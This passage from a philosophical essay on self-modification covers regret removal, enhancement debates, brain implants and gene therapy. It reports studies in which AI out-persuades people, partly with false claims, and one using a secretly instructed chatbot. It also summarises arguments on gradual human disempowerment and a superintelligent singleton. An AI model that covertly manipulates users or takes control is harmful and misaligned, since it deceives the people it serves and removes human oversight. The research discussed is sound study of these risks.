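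Vera's change of values causes a further difficulty that more information would not remove. She now thinks people without regret are shallow and would rate such a life at 30, but after the operation she might rate it at 90. The operation's expected value is 29 by her present values and 83 by her later ones. If she would rate her old life at 50 both before and after, the operation is a serious mistake by her present values and a great success by her later ones. The theory provides a way to weigh outcomes but no way to choose between the two sets of values.

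She could ask former patients, but none of them will regret the operation, so surveying a thousand would be no more useful on that point than surveying ten. The same problem limits Bradshaw and ter Meulen's proposal to judge enhancements by whether people are still glad of them years later, because gladness is poor evidence when the change itself may have produced it.

Other people can supply better evidence, such as whether the patients keep their friends and stop repeating mistakes. In 2004, Nathalie Camille and colleagues compared how healthy people and people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, chose between gambles. The healthy players felt regret when they saw that the other gamble would have paid more, and they began to choose in ways that avoided regret. Those with the damage reported no regret and did not learn to anticipate it. Brain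 damage is much cruder than the operation Vera wants, but the result is a good reason to worry that a nurse who had the operation might repeat her mistakes.

Paul's argument applies only to people who decide by asking what the outcome would be like for them. Vera might have other reasons, such as needing to work again to support her children, and could weigh those in the ordinary way. In her 2014 book, Paul also suggests that people can choose a new experience to discover who they will become. That describes Todd Huffman and his fingertip magnet rather well, but not Vera, who wants relief and is not curious about life without regret.

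### Values we would want if we knew them

Bostrom's case for exploring posthuman ways of being assumes that people can have reason to seek values they do not yet understand. In 2007 the philosopher Nicholas Agar objected that humans need not adopt the values of beings with superior minds or senses, just as they need not adopt a dog's values because it has a better sense of smell. Hughes and Bostrom each answered him by letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007).

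Bostrom's letter uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, something is a value for you if and only if you would desire to desire it, supposing you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, your values depend on your own dispositions, but they can include things you have never imagined. Someone who has never heard music may have reason to want to appreciate it. Bostrom agrees with Agar that nobody has to defer to a posthuman, who might be clever and corrupt. He claims that fully realising some values people already hold would require posthuman capacities. For example, people want to avoid cancer and dementia, and they still want this at seventy. He estimates that without lethal diseases, and with other causes of death unchanged, life expectancy would be about a thousand years.

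The argument from health is persuasive, because a person can want a longer healthy life without changing any of her values. Lewis's test is harder to apply to Vera. She cannot become perfectly acquainted with life without regret unless she has the operation, which will change her dispositions. If her approval after the operation counted, an implant that made people love whatever had happened to them would always pass. The test therefore has to depend on what Vera would want if she fully understood the new life but had not yet been changed by it, and Paul's argument suggests that nobody can be in that position.

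So Bostrom gives a good reason to think that unfamiliar values may be worth having, but no way to tell which ones are. Vaccari (2019) goes further in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, arguing that the liberal case for becoming posthuman relies on a model of deliberation in which people need reasons to endorse a claim, and that Bostrom's reasons fail. Even if Vaccari goes too far, Bostrom's best examples are of people getting more of what they already want.

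### Agar's limit and Hughes's reply

Agar developed his case in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or near the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. He illustrates the range with Albert Einstein's intellect, the sprinter Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. He bases his position on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. On this view, radical enhancement might promote some human values, such as long life, at the expense of others that matter more.

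For example, Agar predicts that people who never aged would become terrified of accidents, since they would have centuries to lose. He also worries that they would become less attached to the people and causes they love now. They might still be content. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he stresses that someone whose choice was bad by their old values may be glad of it afterwards, because they judge it by new ones.

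Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that the objection depends mostly on this point about changing values and that the appeal to species adds little. Humans share some values, such as love for their kin, but disagree about much else, and nothing obliges them to value remaining human. It may even be human nature to chafe at human limits. Blackford also doubts Agar's prediction that radically enhanced people would stop having children with everyone else and so become a separate species in the biological sense Agar uses.

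Blackford answers that people's present values already include some openness to change. A child wants to grow up while half knowing that adults care about different things. Blackford borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard between aspiring to a particular way of life, as a medical student does, and setting off on an adventure without knowing what one is looking for. A medical student can watch doctors and ask them questions. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so the first people to try it would be adventurers, and he thinks they have reason to hesitate.

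He also says that if our ancestors had foreseen how values would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos. This is true, but it cannot settle the argument with Agar, because we judge those changes by the values they gave us. People in a future we would hate might likewise say that we might have prevented changes they see as beneficial.

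Hughes, one of four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*, published a partial concession on 24 October 2026. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) still rejects Agar's argument as applied to human beings, because it depends on a sharp break between humans and whatever follows them. Spectacles, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants have all changed what human bodies can do without producing a new species with separate interests. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people will also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

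Hughes thinks Agar's argument does succeed against the creation of alien machine minds. Evolution has explored only a small part of the space of possible minds, and machines could come from anywhere in it. He describes superintelligent machines as arriving all at once, "aligned with profit and opaque even to their creators". He still leaves citizenship open to them through what he calls a conservative immigration policy, under which machine minds with interests of their own would gain legal status as they earned trust.

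Hughes relies mainly on differences in speed and familiarity, not on the difference between flesh and silicon. This makes his position more consistent than it may look, but it leaves a gap in how it deals with humans. A person could remain part of a family while a long series of modest changes gave her values her family could no longer understand. A single change can also alter someone's values a great deal without making her superhuman. Vera's operation would leave her well within the range of human ability, so a rule against radical enhancement would not cover it.

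Hughes noticed the gap himself in his 2007 letter, where he asked when choosing to modify one's brain becomes equivalent to selling oneself into slavery. He also asked whether posthumans might remove all fellow-feeling, and concluded that society would have to limit its members' freedom to preserve their capacity for solidarity. Regret is presumably part of that capacity, since it is one of the things that make people apologise.

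### Which traits people want to keep

Most people seem to treat their character differently from their abilities. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. People also rated how fundamental each of nineteen traits was to a person's identity. According to *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), a Mind Hacks blog post on the research, they rated reflexes and rote memory the least fundamental, and empathy and kindness the most.

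The more fundamental the trait, the less people wanted to enhance it. Between 35% and 54% would enhance traits such as memory, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. They mentioned authenticity as a concern more than anything else.

People were also reluctant to enhance their social comfort, which would have benefited them directly. That makes it less likely that they turned down kindness because it mostly benefits others, or because they thought they were kind enough already. Riis and his colleagues also tested the role of identity by changing the advertising. When a slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones.

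This is good evidence that identity matters to people, but it is also slightly alarming for consent, because the drug was the same under either slogan. A clinic could tell Vera that the operation would make her a new woman, or that it would restore the woman she was before that night, and the second description might well persuade her where the first did not.

A much larger American survey found a similar effect for changes that have little to do with character. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, showed each of 5,556 people a description of one cosmetic, health or productivity technology. About 53% said they would adopt it. Describing the same change in ability as an enhancement rather than a restoration lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as the prospect of severe side effects did. Among people shown a health or productivity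 technology, about 28% would have refused it no matter how large the benefit.

No value of v would have changed those people's minds, so they were not weighing the options as expected-value theory recommends. They may have been protecting a principle, or just answering a hypothetical question firmly. Most of them did not want to stop anyone else. Only about 6% of the whole sample favoured a ban, and the most popular policy was to keep the technology legal under strict controls. The refusers' tolerance resembles the attitude that morphological freedom requires. Riis and his colleagues likewise found that people's moral views of a drug strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

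### Deciding what someone else will value

Vera at least chooses for herself. Parents who selected a child's genes would be choosing for someone who had no values yet, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought this would damage the child's freedom. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he compares genetic design with upbringing. A daughter can argue with her parents about how they raised her and, as an adult, reject much of it, but she cannot do the same with the genes they chose for her. Habermas feared that a designed person might not be able to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

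Bostrom replies that a person would be mistaken to think she had less choice over her life because her parents had picked her genes, since she would not have chosen them if they had been left to chance either. If her parents gave her better health, more talents or more self-control, she would probably have more options. He accepts that some designed people might still feel oppressed by knowing their genes were chosen, but he would weigh that risk against the risks of an unmodified genome, which can be grave.

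This reply is strong when parents add capacities that serve almost any aim, but weaker when they choose the aims themselves. If two violinists select for a daughter who will love the violin and succeed, she will thank them, but her gratitude will come from the passion they gave her. Plenty of parents try to produce such a passion with lessons from the age of four, but a child can come to hate her lessons. Whether she could also come to hate the violin after genetic selection depends on how firmly genes can fix a passion, and a trait influenced by many genes and by experience would probably leave her a good deal of room. Habermas's objection is therefore strongest against techniques that fix a value permanently. Parents could not plausibly assume, for example, that their baby would agree to losing her capacity for regret.

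A government might have a more urgent reason to change people's values. Savulescu and his fellow philosopher Ingmar Persson argue that scientific progress is giving small groups the power to kill huge numbers of people, for instance with engineered diseases, and that cognitive enhancement would put this power within reach of more groups. They conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, changes that make people behave better, perhaps by increasing empathy or reducing aggression. Nobody has a reliable way to do this, and early hopes for the hormone oxytocin faded as later studies cast doubt on whether it makes people more trusting.

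Carter quotes Persson and Savulescu's view that safe moral enhancements should probably be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. If one person in a million would release a plague, a voluntary programme could reach 99% of the population and still miss all of those people. Carter thinks the findings of Riis and his colleagues strengthen this view. The findings show that few people would volunteer to become kinder, but the argument for compulsion depends on the cruellest people being the most reluctant, which the findings do not show.

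Vojin Rakić, who has considered a voluntary programme, raised another problem that Carter discusses. People who became more empathetic might be easier for everyone else to manipulate, which would give even a well-meaning person a reason to wait for others to go first, much as the two workers each had a reason not to be the only one unenhanced.

Compulsory moral enhancement conflicts with the right to refuse. A defender could answer that no one has a right to remain a danger to others, and that states already imprison dangerous people. But a prisoner keeps the values he needs to condemn his imprisonment, and a pupil can leave school disagreeing with his teachers. A drug in the water that changed what people cared about might remove their objections along with their aggression. If officials chose the wrong change, perhaps by mistaking obedience for goodness, hardly anyone would be left to tell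 them, and the mistake might never be corrected.

The public seems to distinguish drugs from other methods. *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement* describes a survey in which people imagined that their own child was either bullying another pupil or being bullied. The researchers asked whether they would support an anti-bullying programme, with or without drugs, and whether they would require it for children at risk or for the whole population. People were significantly more troubled by the version with drugs. Their reaction does not prove them right, since a drug might be gentler than a humiliating course of therapy. Whether the child can still question the result matters more than the method.

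### Can any safeguard protect Vera?

The clinic could reduce the danger to Vera by suppressing her regret with an implant, which she could later have switched off, instead of destroying it with surgery. But she might never ask for that, because regret is a large part of what makes people undo their decisions. She could still conclude that the implant had been a bad idea, but she would feel much less urgency about switching it off. Paul also warns that some choices only seem reversible, because nobody can undo the experience of having lived with them. If Vera switched her regret back on after ten years, she might regret ten years of careless remarks and broken promises all at once.

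A gradual approach would address the problem of not knowing what the new life is like. Vera could reduce her regret by a fifth, live that way for six months and then decide whether to continue. She might find that she slept well at half strength and needed nothing more. Similarly, Blackford favours moderate steps for society as a whole because they let people stop and assess the results.

But each decision would change the person who made the next one. Suppose Vera's regret starts at 100, and at every stage she is willing to lose up to a fifth of what remains. Today she would refuse anything that took her below 80. Once she is at 80 she will accept 64, then about 51, and after ten such steps she will be at about 11. She would have agreed to every step, though at the start she would have rejected the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love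 as working this way, through steps that are not transformative on their own, such as smiling at a stranger or having coffee together. Few people think lovers need protection from such gradual change. But lovers can usually look back and judge where they have ended up, and Vera's steps weaken one of the capacities she would use to do that. She would do better to write down a limit at the start and compare each stage with the original 100, not with the stage before.

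The clinic could also make her wait a year. This would protect her if she had asked for the operation in the week of the anniversary, and give her time to try ordinary therapy for guilt. If she still wanted the operation, the clinic would know her wish was stable. But neither she nor the clinic would know any more about what life without regret is like, so a waiting period mainly guards against impulsive choices and clever advertising.

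Finally, Vera could leave instructions for her later self. She might write that if she ever harmed a patient and felt nothing, a doctor should switch the implant off. But when the doctor came to do it, her later self might refuse. Philosophers have argued over a similar conflict in dementia. Ronald Dworkin held that a person's earlier, considered wishes should govern her treatment even if she is now happy and has forgotten them, while Rebecca Dresser thought doctors should serve the patient's current interests. Vera's later self has a better claim than a patient with severe dementia, because she can reason, understand the instruction and refuse it. Overriding her would mean changing a competent adult's brain against her will, and morphological freedom forbids that more clearly than anything else.

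Vera can avoid that conflict with a periodic break, like the one that would let the islanders reconsider their implants. She could consent to an implant that suppresses part of her regret for two years and then stops by itself. A doctor could restart it only after she had spent some months with her regret restored. Nobody would have to force anything on her when the implant stopped, since she would have received everything she asked for. She would then decide whether to continue while she was able to regret the last two years. She might still judge the implant unfairly, because the first weeks without it could be dreadful, so the break should be long enough for her to settle.

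Someone who bases the right on autonomy alone will object that nobody imposes such terms on parents or monks, whose choices also change them for good. That is a reasonable complaint against a law forbidding the permanent operation outright. But a parent can still come to wish she had stayed childless, and a monk can still leave his monastery in despair. Vera is asking to lose the capacity that would make her want to reverse her choice, and a surgeon who offered her only the temporary implant would deny her very little that she needs.

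## What changes when AI makes self-modification cheap?

The changes people can buy in late 2026 are modest, and most of them treat illness. No clinic can sell Vera an implant that suppresses regret. AI may soon make many more changes available, and it may also make some of them harder to refuse.

### What people can choose in late 2026

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. On 13 March 2026 China's medical regulator approved one called NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle. According to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026), it was the first implant of its kind to win market approval anywhere. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that doctors tested it on 32 patients. In July they gave it to the first commercial recipient, who had been unable to grasp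 objects since a car accident ten years earlier. When the patient thinks about moving a hand, a robotic glove moves it. Few people qualify, because recipients must be between 18 and 60, have partial paralysis from a neck injury and retain some movement in their upper arms (BrainFacts, 2026).

Neuralink, the American company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has larger ambitions but no approved product. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in its studies. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Healthy people cannot get either implant, and *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) finds that they have no compelling use for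 one yet.

Gene therapy is further along, but expensive. In November 2023 Britain became the first country to approve a treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. Its American list price is $2.2 million. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit designed for his own rare mutation, which a large team had produced in about six months. Healthy people who want gene therapy have to look elsewhere. On the Honduran island of Roatán, the company Minicircle has charged about $25,000 for a gene therapy for follistatin, the muscle protein Elizabeth Parrish wanted more of, though there is little published evidence that the therapy works.

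In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began offering parents who use in vitro fertilisation a $5,999 service that compares up to 20 embryos on disease risks and on predicted traits such as height and IQ. The gains are probably small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, using the genetic predictors available then. Editing embryos is still prohibited in most places. After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

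American law has become more permissive about experimental treatments for adults. Since 2018 a federal act has let people with life-threatening illnesses ask companies for drugs that have passed only the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety in small groups. In 2023 Montana extended this to people without life-threatening illnesses, and in 2025 it created a licence for clinics that sell such treatments.

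Advances in AI have already helped bring brain implants into clinical use, according to Chu (2026) in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. Machine learning finds the patterns in noisy brain signals that go with an intended movement or word. In 2024 a Californian team let a man who had nearly lost his speech to motor neurone disease talk through a computer with about 97% accuracy, partly by using a language model to predict likely next words. The same year, the company Profluent reported that an AI-designed gene editor had worked in human cells. Cheap AI-designed enhancements for healthy people are still only a forecast.

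### Cheaper discovery and rare tastes

Suppose 50 people want a particular new sense, and developing it costs €10 million. Each must pay €200,000 towards development, plus perhaps €40,000 for surgery and follow-up. If AI cuts the development cost to €500,000, each person's total falls from €240,000 to €50,000. If a million people wanted the same sense, development would cost only €10 each even without AI, so AI would save each person almost nothing.

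High development costs push companies towards the few modifications that millions of people will buy, so making new ones cheap to discover helps people with rare tastes most. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for many ways of life.

But the €40,000 remains, and so does the need for testing. Fifty customers are too few for a large clinical trial. The FDA let doctors treat KJ Muldoon without one because his disease was likely to kill him. In November 2025, its leaders proposed a way to approve treatments for very rare diseases on evidence from a handful of patients. A healthy person who wants a new sense has much more to lose from a mistake. Regulators could reasonably refuse to allow her treatment on so little evidence, and she might then go to Montana or Roatán, where she would learn less about the risks.

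Cheap treatments would also put more people in the deaf man's position of having to explain why they refused one. If AI produced treatments for shyness, baldness, short sleep and poor memory within a few years, most people would have to explain why they had turned down several of them.

### Competing with machines

Musk argues that people need brain implants because AI communicates much faster than they do. In a September 2026 interview, he said people communicate at about 100 bits a second at most, while computers exchange trillions (快科技, *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽*, 2026). He said even a friendly AI that wanted to serve people would find talking to them like talking to a tree, a comparison Fortune (2024) had already reported. Musk believes faster communication would bring machines closer to what people want. Neuralink's long-term goal is a symbiosis in which people handle information fast enough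 to compete with AI.

Today's brain implants fall far short of the speeds Elon Musk predicts. In 2024, Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, moved a cursor at about eight bits a second. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August of that year, Musk guessed that implants might reach a million bits a second within five years. He added that two people could talk at such speeds only if both had implants. Each new user would therefore make implants more useful to other users and exclude people without them from more conversations.

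A faster connection may not help much if thinking is the slow part. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people type, play video games and solve puzzles at roughly 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, Musk's symbiosis would require changing thought itself, a much deeper modification than a new way to move a cursor.

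Even an implant that worked would protect workers from AI less well than Musk suggests. Suppose an accountant earns €200 a day, and an implant lets her check 25% more accounts. She would gain an advantage over other accountants. But if AI can do the work she now does in a day for €10, no employer will pay her much more than €10 a day without the implant, or €12.50 with it.

The pressure to augment should be strongest while AI does most of a job but a person must still do the rest. Suppose AI prepares accounts almost free, but a human must approve each one. An ordinary accountant can approve 20 a day, and one with a brain implant can approve 40. A firm with 2,000 accounts a day needs 100 ordinary accountants or 50 with implants, so it will prefer those with implants, and half the jobs will disappear. Once the firm no longer needs human approval, the implants will be worth little to it, but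 the accountants will still have them.

Bublitz and colleagues expect competition for jobs to push people into accepting damage to their health, and compare it to doping. This prediction is based on incentives, since no employer can yet hire workers with consumer implants. It is plausible because when one worker enhances, a competing worker is under pressure to do the same. AI adds a rival that keeps improving, so one round of enhancement may not keep a worker competitive for long.

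### Advice from a persuasive machine

Someone considering an implant will probably ask a chatbot about it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested in four experiments whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to change their minds, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

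Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the non-political chat did. Winners of a persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a second experiment, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

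The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

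AI also increased how much people gave to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating.

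All these people had agreed to talk with someone who wanted to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tested what a company could do by secretly instructing a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

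Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, the secret persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21. The secret persuader rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Users who had more conversations about basic income were not more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

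The lack of openings would matter much less for choices about the body, because a woman who is considering an implant brings up the subject herself, perhaps every evening for a month. Her conversations would look more like the 14-minute discussions that changed people's minds. But an operation costs money and hurts, unlike a change of view on a policy, and she will probably also ask a doctor and her family. Many people in the American survey of enhancement would have refused a technology whatever its benefit. A 13-point shift in opinion would therefore not mean that another 13% of people had surgery.

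Persuasion fades, so a voter who changes her mind in March can change it back before November, but a patient who was persuaded to have surgery still has the result after the persuasion fades. These findings are a better argument for a waiting period than any Vera had, because most of the effect of a persuasive conversation should be gone after some months. A waiting period would not work if the patient kept consulting the same chatbot during it.

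Honest advice can cause a different problem if many people rely on the same few systems. If 1,000 people each choose an implant separately, with a 10% chance of error, about 100 come to harm. If half instead follow one chatbot and half follow another, and each chatbot independently has a 10% chance of recommending a harmful implant, the average is still 100, but there is an 18% chance that 500 people come to harm and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Letting people choose for themselves would then offer much less of the protection against large mistakes that Sandberg values, even though no official had made the choice for them.

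### Implants that need updates

Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the implant's fine electrode threads had slipped out of place. Neuralink's engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing the software, which spared him another operation. His new ability depended on a company that was willing and able to keep working on it. In *The Merge*, Vance remarks that the first implant was bound to be the worst Neuralink would ever make, so early users also have a reason to want replacements.

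A purely negative right to morphological freedom would forbid anyone to forcibly remove a person's implant, but it would not oblige anyone to repair it. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she felt it had become part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to buy the device but eventually had to have it removed. More than 350 people had artificial retinas from Second Sight when the company stopped supporting them around 2020.

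A company that stays in business can use this dependence to charge more. Suppose an implant is worth €400 a month to its owner and a rival offers an equally good one for €100 a month. Switching requires brain surgery that costs €12,000, or €200 a month over five years. Her present supplier can charge her almost €300 a month before switching would save her money. Ann's moving costs weakened her position in Nozick's communities in the same way.

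Regulators also control what an implant can do. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) reports that patients testing the company's Connexus implant can now connect it to their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate FDA permission for each device, though they must still connect through the company's system. A government that could switch off such connections, or demand a particular update, would have a power over people with implants that it does not have over people with tattoos.

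Bublitz and colleagues fear monthly subscriptions for brain functions. They point out that since the abolition of slavery, the law has held that nobody can own another person's body, and they want lawmakers to apply that principle to implants and the AI that runs them. That is a good start, but the owner of an implant also needs the means to maintain it. The law could require sellers to set aside money for repairs and removal, and to publish the software if they go out of business. The owner should also be able to refuse an update that changes how the implant affects her, since her original consent did not cover that change.

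### When institutions no longer need people

People can often refuse an employer or a government because it needs their cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need without any machine rebelling or any company seizing power. In its account, economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

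If AI does the work, this second reason disappears and the first grows weaker. Firms that insist on human workers lose to firms that don't, and wages shrink as a share of income. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that depend on oil revenue, which need to answer less to their citizens. People might still be richer than today but have little influence over what the economy produces. In the worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

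Redistribution would help people pay their bills, but it could make them more dependent on their government. A government that now relies on its citizens' work for tax revenue would instead be paying their incomes out of the profits of AI.

The right to refuse modification becomes weaker when AI can do the work of the people refusing. Suppose 1,000 nurses go on strike because their hospital demands memory implants, and the strike costs the hospital €500,000 a day. If AI and robots can do 96% of the nurses' work, the strike costs only €20,000 a day, and the hospital can wait. If the nurses lose their jobs and live on a public income, officials might later pay less to anyone who declines a treatment that would lower health costs. Nobody would force the treatment on the nurses, but they could no longer put pressure on officials by withholding their work.

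An institution that does not need people's work has less reason to improve their memories. The pressure to become more productive might fade along with the jobs. Officials would have more reason to favour changes that made people cheaper to look after, or more content with having little to do. Kulveit and colleagues mention drugs that make it easy to remain in pleasant mental states. This is close to Kass's fear of a comfortable society that nobody had to impose, except that someone might now have a financial interest in it.

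The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while hospitals still needed a tenth of their nurses, that tenth could have considerable power. Governments also have reasons to behave well besides their dependence on labour. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil after 1969 and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. Its example suggests people should secure their rights while they still have bargaining power, and gives some hope that those rights would last.

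### Could abundance make refusal affordable?

AI might also make it much cheaper to live without modification. The deaf man's €60,000 operation would have paid for itself in two years only because his interpreters cost €30,000 a year. If AI captions and translation could meet his needs for €500 a year, the operation would take 120 years to pay for itself. The health official would lose his financial reason to press for it, and the man could keep his job and go on signing at home.

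A worker who refuses an implant today may lose the wage she lives on. If AI made food, housing and medicine very cheap, or gave everyone a generous income, she could miss out on a bonus and still live well. A group that wanted to live without implants could buy what it needed without competing for jobs. On this view, abundance would protect the right to refuse better than any rule about employers, because refusal would no longer threaten anyone's livelihood.

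This is the best answer to the fear that competition will force everyone to change, but it works only for goods that AI can multiply. AI cannot make more beachfront or give everybody the highest status. Its protection also depends on whether people own their income or receive it at someone's discretion. Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, regardless of their income, though it withholds the money from people imprisoned for a felony. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Someone who relied on such a payment to refuse an implant would be safer if she owned shares herself, or if the constitution guaranteed that the payment could not depend on what she did to her body.

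### Cognitive liberty and the UNESCO recommendation

Cognitive liberty is the closest concept in current legal debate to morphological freedom for the brain. *Neurorights*, a comparison of legal reforms, defines it as people's power to decide what happens in their own minds, including whether to use neurotechnology. It usually appears alongside mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which means preserving a person's identity through technological change. Psychological continuity could conflict with cognitive liberty. Vera wants to interrupt her continuity, at least in one respect, and a court that valued continuity highly might not let her.

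In November 2025 the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. It rejects explicit and implicit coercion to use the technology, according to a summary by UNESCO's national commissions in Britain, Canada and Germany. Workers must opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time, and employers must consult them and decide jointly with them before introducing the technology. Healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. Any policy on enhancement must avoid worsening inequality or discrimination.

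These rules protect refusal much better than a ban on forced surgery does, because they account for employers who pressure people without threatening them. They do less for people who want to change. The summary supports free and informed decisions about one's own nervous system but mentions no right to enhancement.

The protection has large gaps where AI is concerned. An employer could obey every rule about consent and still promote whoever approved the most accounts, or replace everyone with AI. The recommendation asks governments to address nudging by neurotechnology, but neither an ordinary chatbot that talks someone into an implant nor a gene therapy for muscles is neurotechnology. A worker can opt out of a headband by taking it off, but opting out of an implant may require an operation that somebody has to pay for. The recommendation is also not legally binding, as Inside Privacy notes.

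Most existing binding laws cover data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and two years later its supreme court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Such laws could stop an employer from collecting a worker's brain data without permission, but not from preferring workers with implants.

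Bublitz and colleagues want to keep implants for healthy people off the market until researchers can reliably test their effects on the mind, though they admit that developing such a test may take years. A defender of morphological freedom would object that competent adults could decide for themselves, and that people learn what a device is like by using it. But patients already use implants for medical reasons, and their experience can provide much of the evidence. A temporary moratorium would therefore prevent less learning than it seems to, but it would need a clear condition for ending it. Without one, regulators could keep asking for more evidence, and only people who were ill would have the right to change themselves.

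In *Legal and ethical reforms for neurotechnological advancements in the global south*, Botes, Lavazza and Ray (2026) ask who will have the power to decide what protecting the mind means, and whose history and priorities will shape the answer. A single binding treaty could stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules, but it would impose one answer on societies that disagree about what a mind needs protection from. Under a non-binding recommendation, one country can permit consumer implants while its neighbour forbids them, and each can see how the other's citizens fare.

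## Should a superintelligent AI decide humanity's future?

Countries can compare their rules on brain implants only while nobody sets the rules for all of them. So far, people who wanted to redesign all of society have lacked the power to do it. In 1825 the Welsh manufacturer Robert Owen bought a town in Indiana, named it New Harmony and invited people to live there on cooperative principles. They quarrelled over work, property and government, and the community broke up after about two years. Owen needed hundreds of people to follow his plan and had no way to force them to.

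A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might not need anyone's cooperation, because it could do the work of officials, engineers and police itself. It might also know each person well enough to avoid a planner's usual mistakes. That would greatly weaken Nozick's objection that nobody knows enough to describe the best society, but not Berlin's claim that good things exclude one another. If one such system gained control of the world, it would be a singleton, and somebody would have had to choose its goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by six forecasters, predicts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

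### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an aim for AI that would not require its builders to describe a good society. He explained "volition" with the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and cares about what Fred really wants will give him box B.

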